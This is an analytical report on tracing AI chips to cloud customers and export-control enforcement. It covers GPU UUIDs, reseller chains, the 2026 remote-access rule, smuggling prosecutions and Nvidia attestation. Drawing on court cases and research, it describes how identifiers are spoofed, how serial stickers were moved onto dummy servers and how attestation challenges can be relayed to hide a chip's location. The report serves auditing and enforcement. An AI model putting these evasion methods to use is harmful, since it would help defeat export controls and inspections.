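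Resellers cause a more serious break. Suppose the neocloud leases 100 servers to a broker for a year, and the broker rents them out by the hour. The neocloud's placement record shows one tenant for the whole year. The broker has its own instance IDs, accounts and invoices, possibly in another country, and these share no field with the neocloud's records unless somebody planned for one. GPU UUIDs could be that shared field. If the broker logs the UUIDs behind each rental, an auditor can match them with the neocloud's inventory and then use the broker's records to find the real user. If the broker's customers resell in turn, the auditor has to repeat this at each level, and any of the companies can refuse.

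An instance can also change servers while keeping its ID. On AWS, stopping and restarting an instance usually moves it to different hardware, whereas rebooting it does not. Google moves many virtual machines between servers while they are running, though it has generally had to stop those with GPUs for maintenance. A monthly invoice for an instance therefore does not establish that it used the same chips all month, which would require a timestamped record of which servers hosted it.

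Linking a chip to a customer is harder because the records along the chain are kept for very different lengths of time. Kubernetes keeps its event log for one hour by default. Prometheus, a monitoring system that often collects the DCGM exporter's output, keeps measurements for 15 days by default. AWS shows customers 90 days of account activity in its standard event history, and Azure keeps its activity log for the same period. Google keeps its main log of administrative actions for 400 days. Companies tend to keep invoices for years, since tax authorities may want them. Providers mostly don't disclose how long they keep their internal placement records.

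Investigators who start a year late may therefore find the inventory and the invoices but no record linking them. They could establish that the neocloud owned the GPU ending in b70c, and that A paid for 2,688 chip-hours on H200s in March, but not that A had that particular GPU.

### Checking who the customer is

Even a complete chain linking a chip to a customer ends at a name on a contract, which may belong to a shell company. Banks address this problem with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Ansari describes the equivalent for computing as verifying a customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key personnel and its stated purpose.

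Ansari rates these checks "near-term", one grade below billing records, because a customer turned away by one provider can go to another or split its work among several in different countries. A single provider can carry out the checks fairly easily. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, as Ansari summarises it, each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and trigger warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code.

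Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks to the largest domestic customers. After President Trump revoked the order, the pressure for customer checks came mainly from export controls, which apply to data centres abroad that use American technology.

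The January 2026 rule on case-by-case exports to China already required the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely, according to its text in the Federal Register. That condition covers chips under a particular kind of licence. The November 2026 rule extended customer checks to data centres around the world.

### What the remote-access rule requires

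The licence requirement in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) depends on how much computing power a data centre gives to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists two dozen such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

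A data centre that was already serving such companies above the limit has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if it wants to continue. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but the rule is already in force.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, WilmerHale and Katten read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a violation. Katten adds that the supplier can avoid this presumption by resolving the doubt before shipping. This gives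 a data centre a strong commercial reason to keep customer records that it can show to others.

The rule also tries to reach the customers behind resellers. According to Katten, it covers a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one, and opaque reseller and broker arrangements can also trigger the licence requirement. Operators may therefore need to know who their customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. For example, a neocloud that leased 100 servers to a broker last year may have no right to see the broker's customer list and no other way to find out who is using the machines.

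The limit of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) also requires bookkeeping. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. If a corporate group has access to 60 eight-GPU servers at one site and 40 at another, the sites provide about 7.6 million and 5.1 million TPP. Each is under the limit, but if they are "linked data centers" that share resources as a unified whole, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Katten advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites.

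Ordinary invoices are poorly suited to this because the limit is on capacity and invoices usually count hours. A customer that rents 800 H200s for one day and one that rents 80 for ten days both use 19,200 chip-hours, but the first has access to about 12.7 million TPP and the second to about 1.3 million. The operator needs usage records with start and end times to tell them apart.

Times also matter because, as WilmerHale explains, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer of the hardware, which needs authorisation. If the neocloud replaced its European tenants with a Chinese one on 100 servers, it would be making such a transfer, even though no chip had moved and no hardware identifier had changed. The placement and usage records would be the evidence of when the transfer happened. Whoever possesses the hardware is responsible, even an operator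 that had no part in importing it.

BIS also maintains that an older rule already covered some of these arrangements, such as those in which a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. National Law Review traces this position to an October 2023 rule that covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention rented computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. If BIS pursues them, operators will have to work out what share of their capacity one customer used two or three years ago, which will be difficult if they have deleted the usage records. Export rules generally require companies to keep covered records for five years, but operators who thought the rules didn't apply to renting out compute had little reason to follow them.

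The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as product suggestions in an online shop, is unclear. According to Katten, the filing with BIS must include the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks the supplier made, but a passage in the rule's preamble suggests that operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days. The exemption is also difficult to check from provider records, because neither placement records nor invoices show whether the GPUs were ranking products or training a chatbot.

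National Law Review's summary of the rule's record-keeping duties mentions no duty to log which chips each customer used. An operator could apparently comply by keeping good customer files and a running total of TPP for each corporate group, without recording any GPU UUIDs. An inspector could then read the total but would struggle to check it against the machines in the building.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its statutory powers to remote access through cloud services. The bill has had some bipartisan support, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the rule on 18 November 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law, and doubts that the agency has authority for every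 part of the rule without it. If a court agreed, suppliers would probably still have to ask about the destination and use of the chips they ship, but BIS would have weaker legal grounds for requiring foreign operators to account for each later change of tenant.

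## How identifiers are faked, copied or lost

The police who found a GPU UUID in a spreadsheet on a suspect's laptop assumed that the spreadsheet was genuine. The suspect could have typed that row by hand or copied it from someone else's monitoring page, and the neocloud's records would still have led to one of its customers. How far to trust an identifier depends on who supplied it and how much that person controls, which ranges from least for a tenant to most for an owner with physical access to the hardware.

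### A tenant inside an instance

A tenant controls the software inside its instance, so it can change the host name, use a different network address and replace the programs that report on the hardware. The nvidia-smi tool only prints text, and a tenant with administrator rights could make it print a different UUID. This would not change the chip or the provider's inventory.

Asking the provider is therefore enough to expose a tenant's false report, because the tenant cannot edit the provider's records. Suppose customer A tells a regulator that it trained a model on eight GPUs when it had rented 80. The placement record shows ten servers instead of one, and the usage record and the invoice are both ten times as large as they would be for eight GPUs.

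A bare-metal tenant has more control and may be able to alter the server's firmware, including its UUID and serial numbers. Careful providers check or rewrite the firmware between customers. They also have their own inventory records from before the rental.

A regulator who hears only from the tenant is much easier to deceive, because a GPU UUID is not secret. Every tenant with direct access to the GPU can read it, the DCGM exporter attaches it to each measurement, and engineers paste it into public forums when they ask for help. A tenant can therefore copy a real UUID in a second, even though its length protects against guessing. If the digits are effectively random, an invented UUID has about a 2 in 10³⁰ chance of matching any of ten million real GPUs.

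A regulator can't detect a copied UUID by checking it against a list of Nvidia's products, because it will be on the list. Asking the machine for its UUID again doesn't help either, because the correct answer never changes and even a laptop with no GPU can give it. If two machines report the same UUID at the same moment, at least one report is false, but the UUID does not show which. The regulator may see no duplicate if the real GPU is broken, in storage or on a network the regulator can't see. A device identity key, which the chip uses to sign a new challenge each time, removes most of these problems unless someone extracts the key or relays the challenge to the real chip.

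### An administrator of the server

The administrator controls the host operating system, the driver, the hypervisor and usually the firmware. They can give a virtual machine a simulated GPU with any well-formed UUID, or change the server's firmware UUID and serial numbers. An administrator who works for the provider may also be able to edit the placement record.

Measurements from the GPU are not much safer. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that they are accessible through firmware interfaces. Of three proposed ways to meter computing on the chip, he considers these counters the weakest against a hostile operator.

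An administrator can change what software reports about a chip much more easily than the identifier stored in the chip. Records held outside a cloud company can expose a false report. Suppose a neocloud tells a regulator that customer A rented server N17 in early March, when it had really rented the server to a restricted company. A's monitoring files for those weeks would not contain the server's GPU UUIDs, and A's bank statements would show no matching payment. The regulator would find this out only if it asked A and A had kept the files.

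In April 2024, io.net, a marketplace where owners connect their GPUs for others to rent, received a large number of false reports of GPUs. Suppliers control their own machines, and io.net receives only the data those machines send. The company's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Suppliers expected to earn digital tokens for taking part, so making one machine look like many could bring a larger share. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that the methods included virtualised GPUs. Some people also used leaked user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on io.net's public display.

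Io.net says it noticed the surge in connections itself. Critics, most prominently Martin Shkreli, had meanwhile pointed out that io.net's figures for available GPUs seemed inconsistent. An io.net executive hinted that Shkreli had ulterior motives, but the company also admitted that it had been displaying GPUs that did not exist.

io.net caught some of the fakes by sending heavy jobs to machines it suspected, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*, a collection of notes about the company. Those with no processing power behind them could not finish the jobs, and io.net banned them. This test can show that a supplier has some real computing power, but not that it has the particular GPU it lists. A supplier with one fast GPU could pass under several names if io.net did not test them all at once.

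Active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). Nobody can work out the number of fakes from this drop, because the update also cut off honest suppliers who had not restarted and updated their software. io.net's own figure of 1.8 million counts attempts to connect.

### A reseller

A reseller of rented compute can give false information about who has which GPUs without tampering with any machine. For example, a broker that leases 100 servers from a neocloud can read their real UUIDs and then give different lists to different people. It could promise the same eight GPUs to two customers, or leave a restricted company off the list it shows to an auditor.

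The neocloud's records make it easier to detect an inflated server count than a false customer name. If the broker claims that its customers were using 120 servers at the same time, the neocloud can say that it leased out only 100. If the broker puts a false name on one rental, the total is still correct, so an auditor would need evidence from further along the chain, such as the payment for that rental or the real user's logs.

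A hardware reseller controls the invoice, the shipping documents and the statement of who will use the machines. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual pattern. A shell company or distributor imports GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, in shipments ranging from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The shell company then disappears, so even an investigator with a complete list of serial numbers may find nobody to question.

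Facts about a server's supposed destination can be harder to fake than paperwork. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a reseller, Flying Tiger Technology, arranged to buy 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia B300 GPUs, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Nvidia and Supermicro required documents about the end user and, for orders of more than eight servers, a site inspection. The defendants allegedly knew and concealed that the supposed destination, the data centre company Chief Telecom, did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. A meter reading or power contract could have revealed the problem before any servers shipped.

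The people charged in Taiwan over illegal AI server exports to China include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two Supermicro sales managers. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager asked his company to approve the order by claiming that the required verification was complete. If so, Nvidia's own file contained a false entry, and another company checking its records against that file would have found that they matched. According to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 of the servers reached China and 56 stayed in Taiwan. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

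### An owner with the hardware in hand

An owner can peel off labels, change boxes, move GPUs between servers and replace whole boards. With enough skill and equipment, an owner might also rewrite the memory that holds a board's serial number. Two American cases show that smugglers can accomplish a lot by tampering only with labels.

In the first, the smugglers hid real GPUs under a false name. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and allege that people working for Gong removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and put on labels for "SANDKYAN",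 a fake company.

Tyler Fox, a special agent at BIS, gives more detail in the sworn complaint against Yuan (Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*). The goods were listed in the export papers as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Around 10 May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. They visited two days later, one of them undercover, and saw people changing the labels. BIS then detained the GPUs.

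The smugglers also needed to tell the chips apart. When the shipment failed to arrive, the intended recipient thought the undercover agent had stolen it. A conspirator offered to pay $1 million for its release, but only after an inspection, and Yuan allegedly helped arrange for six inspectors. For another batch of GPUs, Yuan allegedly told an employee not to attach false labels because they would look suspicious. The employee, who cooperated with the investigation, removed Nvidia's labels and didn't replace them.

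New labels do not change a GPU's UUID or the board serial in its InfoROM. The Wire China reports from court documents that Hsu ordered 300 baseboards from Lenovo, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. If Lenovo kept the serial numbers, investigators could install a seized GPU in a working server and check whether it came from that order, but they would have to find the GPU first. A customs officer looking at a sealed box labeled "adapters" would have no reason to run this check.

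The second case allegedly involved the opposite method, putting real serial numbers on fake machines. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

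The buyer then had to account for machines it no longer had. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers for the manufacturer's compliance staff to inspect. Prosecutors say that some of these were shown during a company audit in August 2025 and again during a Commerce Department inspection. Before the second inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. An inspector who compared the stickers with the sales ledger could have found that every number matched.

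Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, because a machine without working GPUs has no GPU UUIDs to report. The buyer had an excuse for leaving them off, since they were supposedly in storage. An inspector could also have picked several servers at random, opened the cases and compared the tags on the GPU modules with the manufacturer's records.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space. The Justice Department has not said what first alerted investigators, but surveillance cameras recorded the work on the dummy servers.

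Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them remain allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant. According to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

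A skilled owner could do more than move stickers, and a state could do even more. Ansari therefore argues that hardware for governing AI should reveal tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic. For a server, this could start with a numbered seal that breaks when someone opens the case. The seal would not prevent anyone from removing the GPUs, but an inspector who found it broken would know to look inside.

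### Duplicates, replacements and clerical errors

Honest mistakes can produce the same evidence as fraud. One placeholder firmware UUID, 03000200-0400-0500-0006-000700080009, appears on boards from several makers. If an inventory program uses the firmware UUID to tell servers apart, it may merge two servers that share this placeholder into one entry, and eight GPUs will appear to be missing.

One server can also appear to have two firmware UUIDs, because programs differ in how they order the bytes in the first three groups. Early versions of the SMBIOS standard were unclear about this order. One program may print a UUID that starts 00112233-4455-6677, while another prints the same UUID as 33221100-5544-7766. Someone who merges the two programs' lists will count the server twice.

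Repairs produce more convincing false alarms. A manufacturer may repair a faulty GPU that one customer returned and send it to another customer as a replacement. Its UUID then appears in another company's server, perhaps in another country, just as it would if someone had stolen or smuggled the GPU. A provider that has 10,000 GPUs and replaces 1% of them each year replaces about two a week. A repair record explains each replacement, but a dishonest owner could invent one, so an auditor should also ask the manufacturer whether it received the GPU.

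Repartitioning a GPU can distort counts even though the hardware stays the same. If the neocloud deletes seven slices of an H200 and later creates seven more, a monitoring system may record 14 slice UUIDs for one GPU. An investigator who finds one of the old UUIDs a month later may be unable to match it to any GPU.

Administrators often set up one server, copy its disk and install the copy on hundreds of others. These servers can all have the same host name, Linux machine ID and monitoring software ID unless the administrator resets them. Measurements from two servers may then appear under one name. Their GPU UUIDs still differ, which can help an engineer separate the measurements. But if a settings file on the original disk lists a GPU by UUID, every copy will look for a GPU that is in the original server.

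A technician can also record the wrong serial number by scanning the tag on the wrong board or typing two digits in the wrong order. Spreadsheets may treat the 13-digit serials on many Nvidia boards as numbers and display them as something like 1.65E+12. If someone then exports the sheet as plain text, the last digits can be permanently lost.

An auditor needs to know how often an inventory is wrong before treating a mismatch as suspicious. If 1% of entries are wrong in an inventory of 10,000 GPUs, errors alone will produce about 100 mismatches, and eight stolen GPUs could easily go unnoticed among them. The auditor can estimate the error rate by choosing GPUs at random and reading their identifiers directly. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Reading identifiers automatically every day prevents typing mistakes and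 shows when each change happened, though the readings still come from the administrator's software.

### Who can rely on which identifier

Each column of the table assumes that one of the four actors supplied the identifier and may be lying. The cells show who can still rely on it and how. "Provider" means the company that holds the inventory and the placement record.

| Identifier | From a tenant | From a server administrator | From a reseller | From an owner with the hardware |
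|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU UUID or PDI | Provider, by checking its inventory | A tenant with direct access to the GPU, by comparing its own logs | Provider that leased out the GPU | Inspector who reads it from the running machine with trusted software |
| GPU board serial | Provider, by checking its inventory | Inspector who opens the case and reads the tag | Manufacturer, but only to identify the first buyer | Inspector who compares the tag, the software reading and the sales ledger |
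| MIG slice or vGPU UUID | Provider, if it logged the link to the physical GPU | Nobody outside the company | Nobody without the host's records | Nobody |
| Firmware UUID and serials in firmware | Provider, by checking its inventory | Inspector who compares them with the labels | Provider that leased out the server | Nobody without other evidence |
| Labels on the case and box | Nobody; tenants rarely see them | Inspector on site | Buyer who also checks the contents | Nobody without other evidence |
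| Host name, PCI address or network address | Provider, while its records are current | The company's own staff | Nobody without the provider's records | Nobody |

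## Proving a chip's identity with a secret key

A device identity key is harder to copy than the identifiers in that table, because the chip signs messages with the key but never reveals it. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly moved stickers to dummy servers. They could not have moved a key that way, because it is part of the silicon, so the dummies would have been unable to sign a message from an auditor.

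### How a signature shows who holds a key

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The owner signs messages with the private key and keeps it secret, while anyone can check the signatures with the public key. In ECDSA, a common scheme, the private key is a random number *d*. The public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, the result of adding *d* copies of a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate *d* from *Q*. To sign a message, the signer combines *d* with a hash of the message and a new random number. Checking the signature requires only the message, the signature and *Q*, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

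A valid signature shows that the signer holds a certain private key, but not whose key it is. To learn whose it is, the checker needs a certificate, a statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, signed by someone the checker trusts. The signer of a certificate can have a certificate too, which creates a chain ending at a root certificate that the checker has to trust from the start.

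### The attestation sequence on an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia has publicly described its GPU attestation only in outline. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, worked out much of the rest for the H100. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source driver and extracted the reports and certificates that passed through it.

Nvidia developed this procedure for confidential computing, which lets customers use a cloud machine without having to trust its operator. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor and the provider's staff cannot read it. Before sending data to a GPU, the customer wants proof that the GPU is genuine and has the right settings. A program called a verifier obtains this proof as follows:

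1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on the chip, which hold it permanently. Nvidia also issues a device identity certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to create another key pair, called the attestation key. (A measurement is a hash of some firmware or settings.) The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
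3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a dishonest administrator could otherwise supply a whole chain built on a fake root.
4. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
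5. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU returns a report that includes the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware. It signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for that driver and firmware, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements in the report.

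The nonce prevents someone from recording a report and presenting it again later. According to Nvidia's *Attest GPU V3*, it is 64 hexadecimal digits (256 bits) long, so a verifier that chooses nonces at random will practically never repeat one. An administrator could also replay an old reply to the revocation check, from before Nvidia revoked a certificate, so Nvidia's verifier checks each revocation reply for a matching random value.

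Checking firmware signatures at start-up is not enough on its own. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that firmware with a valid signature can still contain a known security hole, and that an administrator can change the GPU's settings. The later comparison with reference measurements is meant to catch both problems.

A GPU's attestation key depends partly on its firmware, so a firmware update can change that key, but the device identity key stays the same. Someone who wants to recognise a GPU over several years should therefore record its device identity certificate, not just the certificate for the key that signed the latest report.

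### The token

A customer can run the verifier or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service returns a token, a signed summary of the results that other programs can check without repeating the work. The token follows a standard format, with one overall result and a separate set of claims for each device. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU in version 3.0. They include the hardware model, the driver version, and whether the nonce matched, the signature was valid, debugging was on, and the measurements matched the reference values.

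Nvidia says in its privacy notice that its remote service also collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and that it deletes them when it no longer needs them to run, secure or troubleshoot the service. Until then, Nvidia could see that a particular chip had sent a request through a particular network address. A company that wanted to avoid this could run a local verifier. Intel (2026) offers one as part of its own attestation service, but the verifier still gets reference measurements and revocation data from Nvidia.

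The procedure relies on Nvidia, which installs the keys, issues the certificates, publishes the reference measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. Anyone who stole the keys Nvidia uses to sign certificates could certify a fake GPU. Outsiders also have limited means to check the design. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors on the H100 produces the report, because Nvidia's patents name one and a 2023 conference talk names the other. They think this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the protected part of the chip. They also found 1,042 control fields that a server's administrator could still read in confidential mode, and called on Nvidia to explain their purpose. The weaknesses they report concern data passing between the CPU and the GPU, and none would give an attacker the identity key.

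### Which GPUs support attestation

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Intel has validated its service with the H100 and the Blackwell-generation B200, and its client software also accepts the H200 and B100. According to Nvidia's *Compatibility*, Blackwell GPUs need driver release 575 or later, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation and server card, needs release 580.

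A GPU's generation does not determine whether it supports confidential computing. The small DGX Spark computer has a Blackwell GPU in its GB10 chip but does not support confidential computing, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Nvidia's description of the token defines one check as passing if the GPU is from the Hopper generation or its predecessor, Ampere. That description is out of date, since Intel shows a sample token in which two Blackwell GPUs pass the check.

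On Hopper GPUs, the main obstacle to attestation is the setup. In another Nvidia forum thread, *GPU authenticity*, the owner of some H100s worried that they might be counterfeit or refurbished. Someone replied that the owner would have to switch the GPU to confidential mode, install it in a machine with a suitable Intel or AMD processor, set up a hypervisor and a guest, and then run the attestation software. A neocloud with older processors might be unable to attest its H200s, and one that rents out bare machines would have to take a server out of service to do so.

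Attestation is easier on Blackwell because Nvidia's Corelib library collects the same kind of evidence without confidential mode. Nvidia says it designed and tested the library for Blackwell. A regulator could therefore ask for attestation across a Blackwell data centre whose customers have never used confidential computing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also applies device identity to whole fleets.

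Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because their eight-GPU server did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. Intel's service now accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so an auditor could check 10,000 GPUs with 1,250 requests.

### What a valid report proves

If the key has stayed secret and Nvidia issued the certificates properly, a valid report proves that a genuine chip with a specific certified key answered a specific challenge and reported the measurements given. If those measurements also match the reference values, the chip was running firmware that Nvidia recognises, with settings it allows.

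If the auditor challenges the GPU in server N17 whose UUID ends in b70c, and the report passes every check, the auditor knows that the chip still works and was reachable in the seconds after the challenge. The neocloud cannot have replaced it with a dummy or a cheaper model.

The attestation report does not show where the chip is. Flashbots, a research company that works on blockchain systems, notes that attestation identifies the code that is running but not "where that code is running". The attestation report also does not establish that the chip is in server N17, because Nvidia's claims do not include the server's firmware UUID or chassis serial. An operator could move the GPU to another supported server and it would pass attestation again.

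The report also has no field for a customer, so the GPU would produce the same kind of report for customer A as for customer B. The measurements cover the GPU's firmware, driver and settings, and not the AI model in its memory. (A processor can measure more of a tenant's software, which the section on deployments discusses.)

A refurbished or smuggled H100 can still pass as genuine, because it has the same fused key it had when it left the factory. Nvidia could revoke the certificate of a GPU it knew was stolen, which would make the GPU fail later checks. The GPU would still run, however, and a buyer who never ran the attestation software would not notice the revocation.

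### The UUID and the certified key

An inventory usually lists GPUs by UUID or serial number, while attestation proves that a chip holds a particular key. An auditor who uses attestation to check an inventory therefore needs to know which key belongs to which UUID or serial number.

Google Cloud offers an interface for submitting attestation evidence from Nvidia GPUs. For each GPU, it has optional fields for the raw report, certificate chain, driver and firmware versions, architecture and UUID. The UUID is a separate text field outside the signed report, so the GPU's signature does not cover it. The signature could still protect the UUID indirectly if the report contained a copy and Google compared the two, but Google doesn't mention such a comparison in its description of the interface.

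Nvidia's documentation gives conflicting evidence about whether the UUID in the token is checked against the signed report, and doesn't settle the question. Version 1.0 of the token included a UUID for each GPU. It also had explicit checks that the driver and firmware versions in the signed report matched those read from the system, but no equivalent check for the UUID. Nvidia's local verifier may therefore have copied the UUID from the driver, which the administrator controls.

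The remote service provides evidence to the contrary. Its version 1.0 tokens also had a UUID claim, but the request described in Nvidia's *Attest GPU V2*, which returns that version, takes only a nonce, the GPU's architecture, and the evidence with its certificate, not a UUID. If the tokens from this interface do include the UUID, the service must either find it in the evidence or look it up.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 have no UUID claim, but they keep one for the universal entity ID, or UEID. Under the token standard, the UEID is meant to permanently identify a single device. Nvidia does not explain how it derives the UEID, but it evidently differs from the UUID, because the remote service's version 1.0 list has both. The UEIDs in Intel's sample token are also too long to be UUIDs. They have 48 decimal digits, while a 128-bit number such as a UUID has at most 39.

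An auditor should therefore treat the UUID sent with a report as an unsigned label. Suppose the neocloud has secretly sold the faulty GPU ending in 4e21, which it removed from N17 in February, but still lists it as a working spare. When the auditor asks for reports from that GPU and the one ending in b70c, the neocloud has b70c answer both challenges and labels one report 4e21. Both reports have valid signatures and fresh nonces. The auditor would count two GPUs by UUID, but both reports come with the same device identity certificate, which shows that one chip answered twice.

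The solution is to record the UUID and the certificate together when nobody has a motive to lie, preferably at the factory or when the server is first installed. An auditor can then match later reports to the certificate, and needs the UUID only to find the inventory entry. The per-device identifier, or PDI, might also link a chip to its certificate. Nvidia runs a public service for its device certificates, and a personal blog post called *GPU TEE* says that anyone with a chip's PDI can retrieve its certificate. If that is right, an auditor could use the PDI that NVML reports to find the certified key. The auditor would still have to challenge the chip, because a PDI is as easy to copy as a UUID.

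### Relays and composite attestation

A signature cannot show how far the challenge travelled to reach the chip. Suppose the neocloud has moved N17 to a country where it is not allowed to operate the chip, but has left a cheap computer at the registered address. When the auditor sends a nonce to that address, the computer forwards it to N17 over the internet and passes back the signed report. Every check succeeds, because the real GPU did answer the challenge. The neocloud can carry out this relay without extracting a key or altering the chip.

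Customers of confidential computing face a different relay attack. Suppose customer B receives one valid report from a processor and another from a GPU. If nothing links the reports, a dishonest operator could have taken them from two different machines. B would believe its virtual machine was using the attested GPU, when the operator had connected it to an unprotected one.

Composite attestation checks the processor and the GPU together. In Intel's version, software in the confidential virtual machine collects evidence from both. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's to Nvidia, and includes Nvidia's result in its own token. Intel recommends this method because a GPU cannot provide complete protection alone, since it depends on the processor to establish trust and to manage the data going in and out.

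The evidence that the devices are connected comes from the encrypted link between them. Putting both results in one token is not enough, since someone could submit evidence from two machines together. The driver in the virtual machine negotiates a shared secret with the GPU, and the two derive keys from it to protect the data they exchange. The processor's report contains measurements of the virtual machine. If these cover the driver and the verifier, B can tell that the expected software is managing the link. An operator who substituted another GPU would not have the keys for the link.

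A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes standardising this combination with a common token for Intel confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Any such token describes the machine only at the time of the check, so an operator who later adds or replaces a GPU has to attest again.

Binding the processor to the GPU prevents an operator from mixing reports from different machines, but it does not prevent the relay to N17, because the processor and the GPU are both there and can respond together. To detect the relay, the auditor has to measure the chip's location or visit it.

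### TEE.fail and physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.) With physical access to a server, they used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to observe the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. From this traffic they recovered secret keys, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Someone with an attestation key can forge a report that an unprotected virtual machine is protected.

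The researchers showed that they could defeat Nvidia's confidential computing with forged processor reports, without extracting a GPU's identity key, because the GPU's protection depends on the processor. For tracking chips, the attack therefore weakens composite attestation more than the GPU's own signature. An auditor can still tell that a genuine GPU answered, but can no longer be sure that it is connected to the virtual machine in the report.

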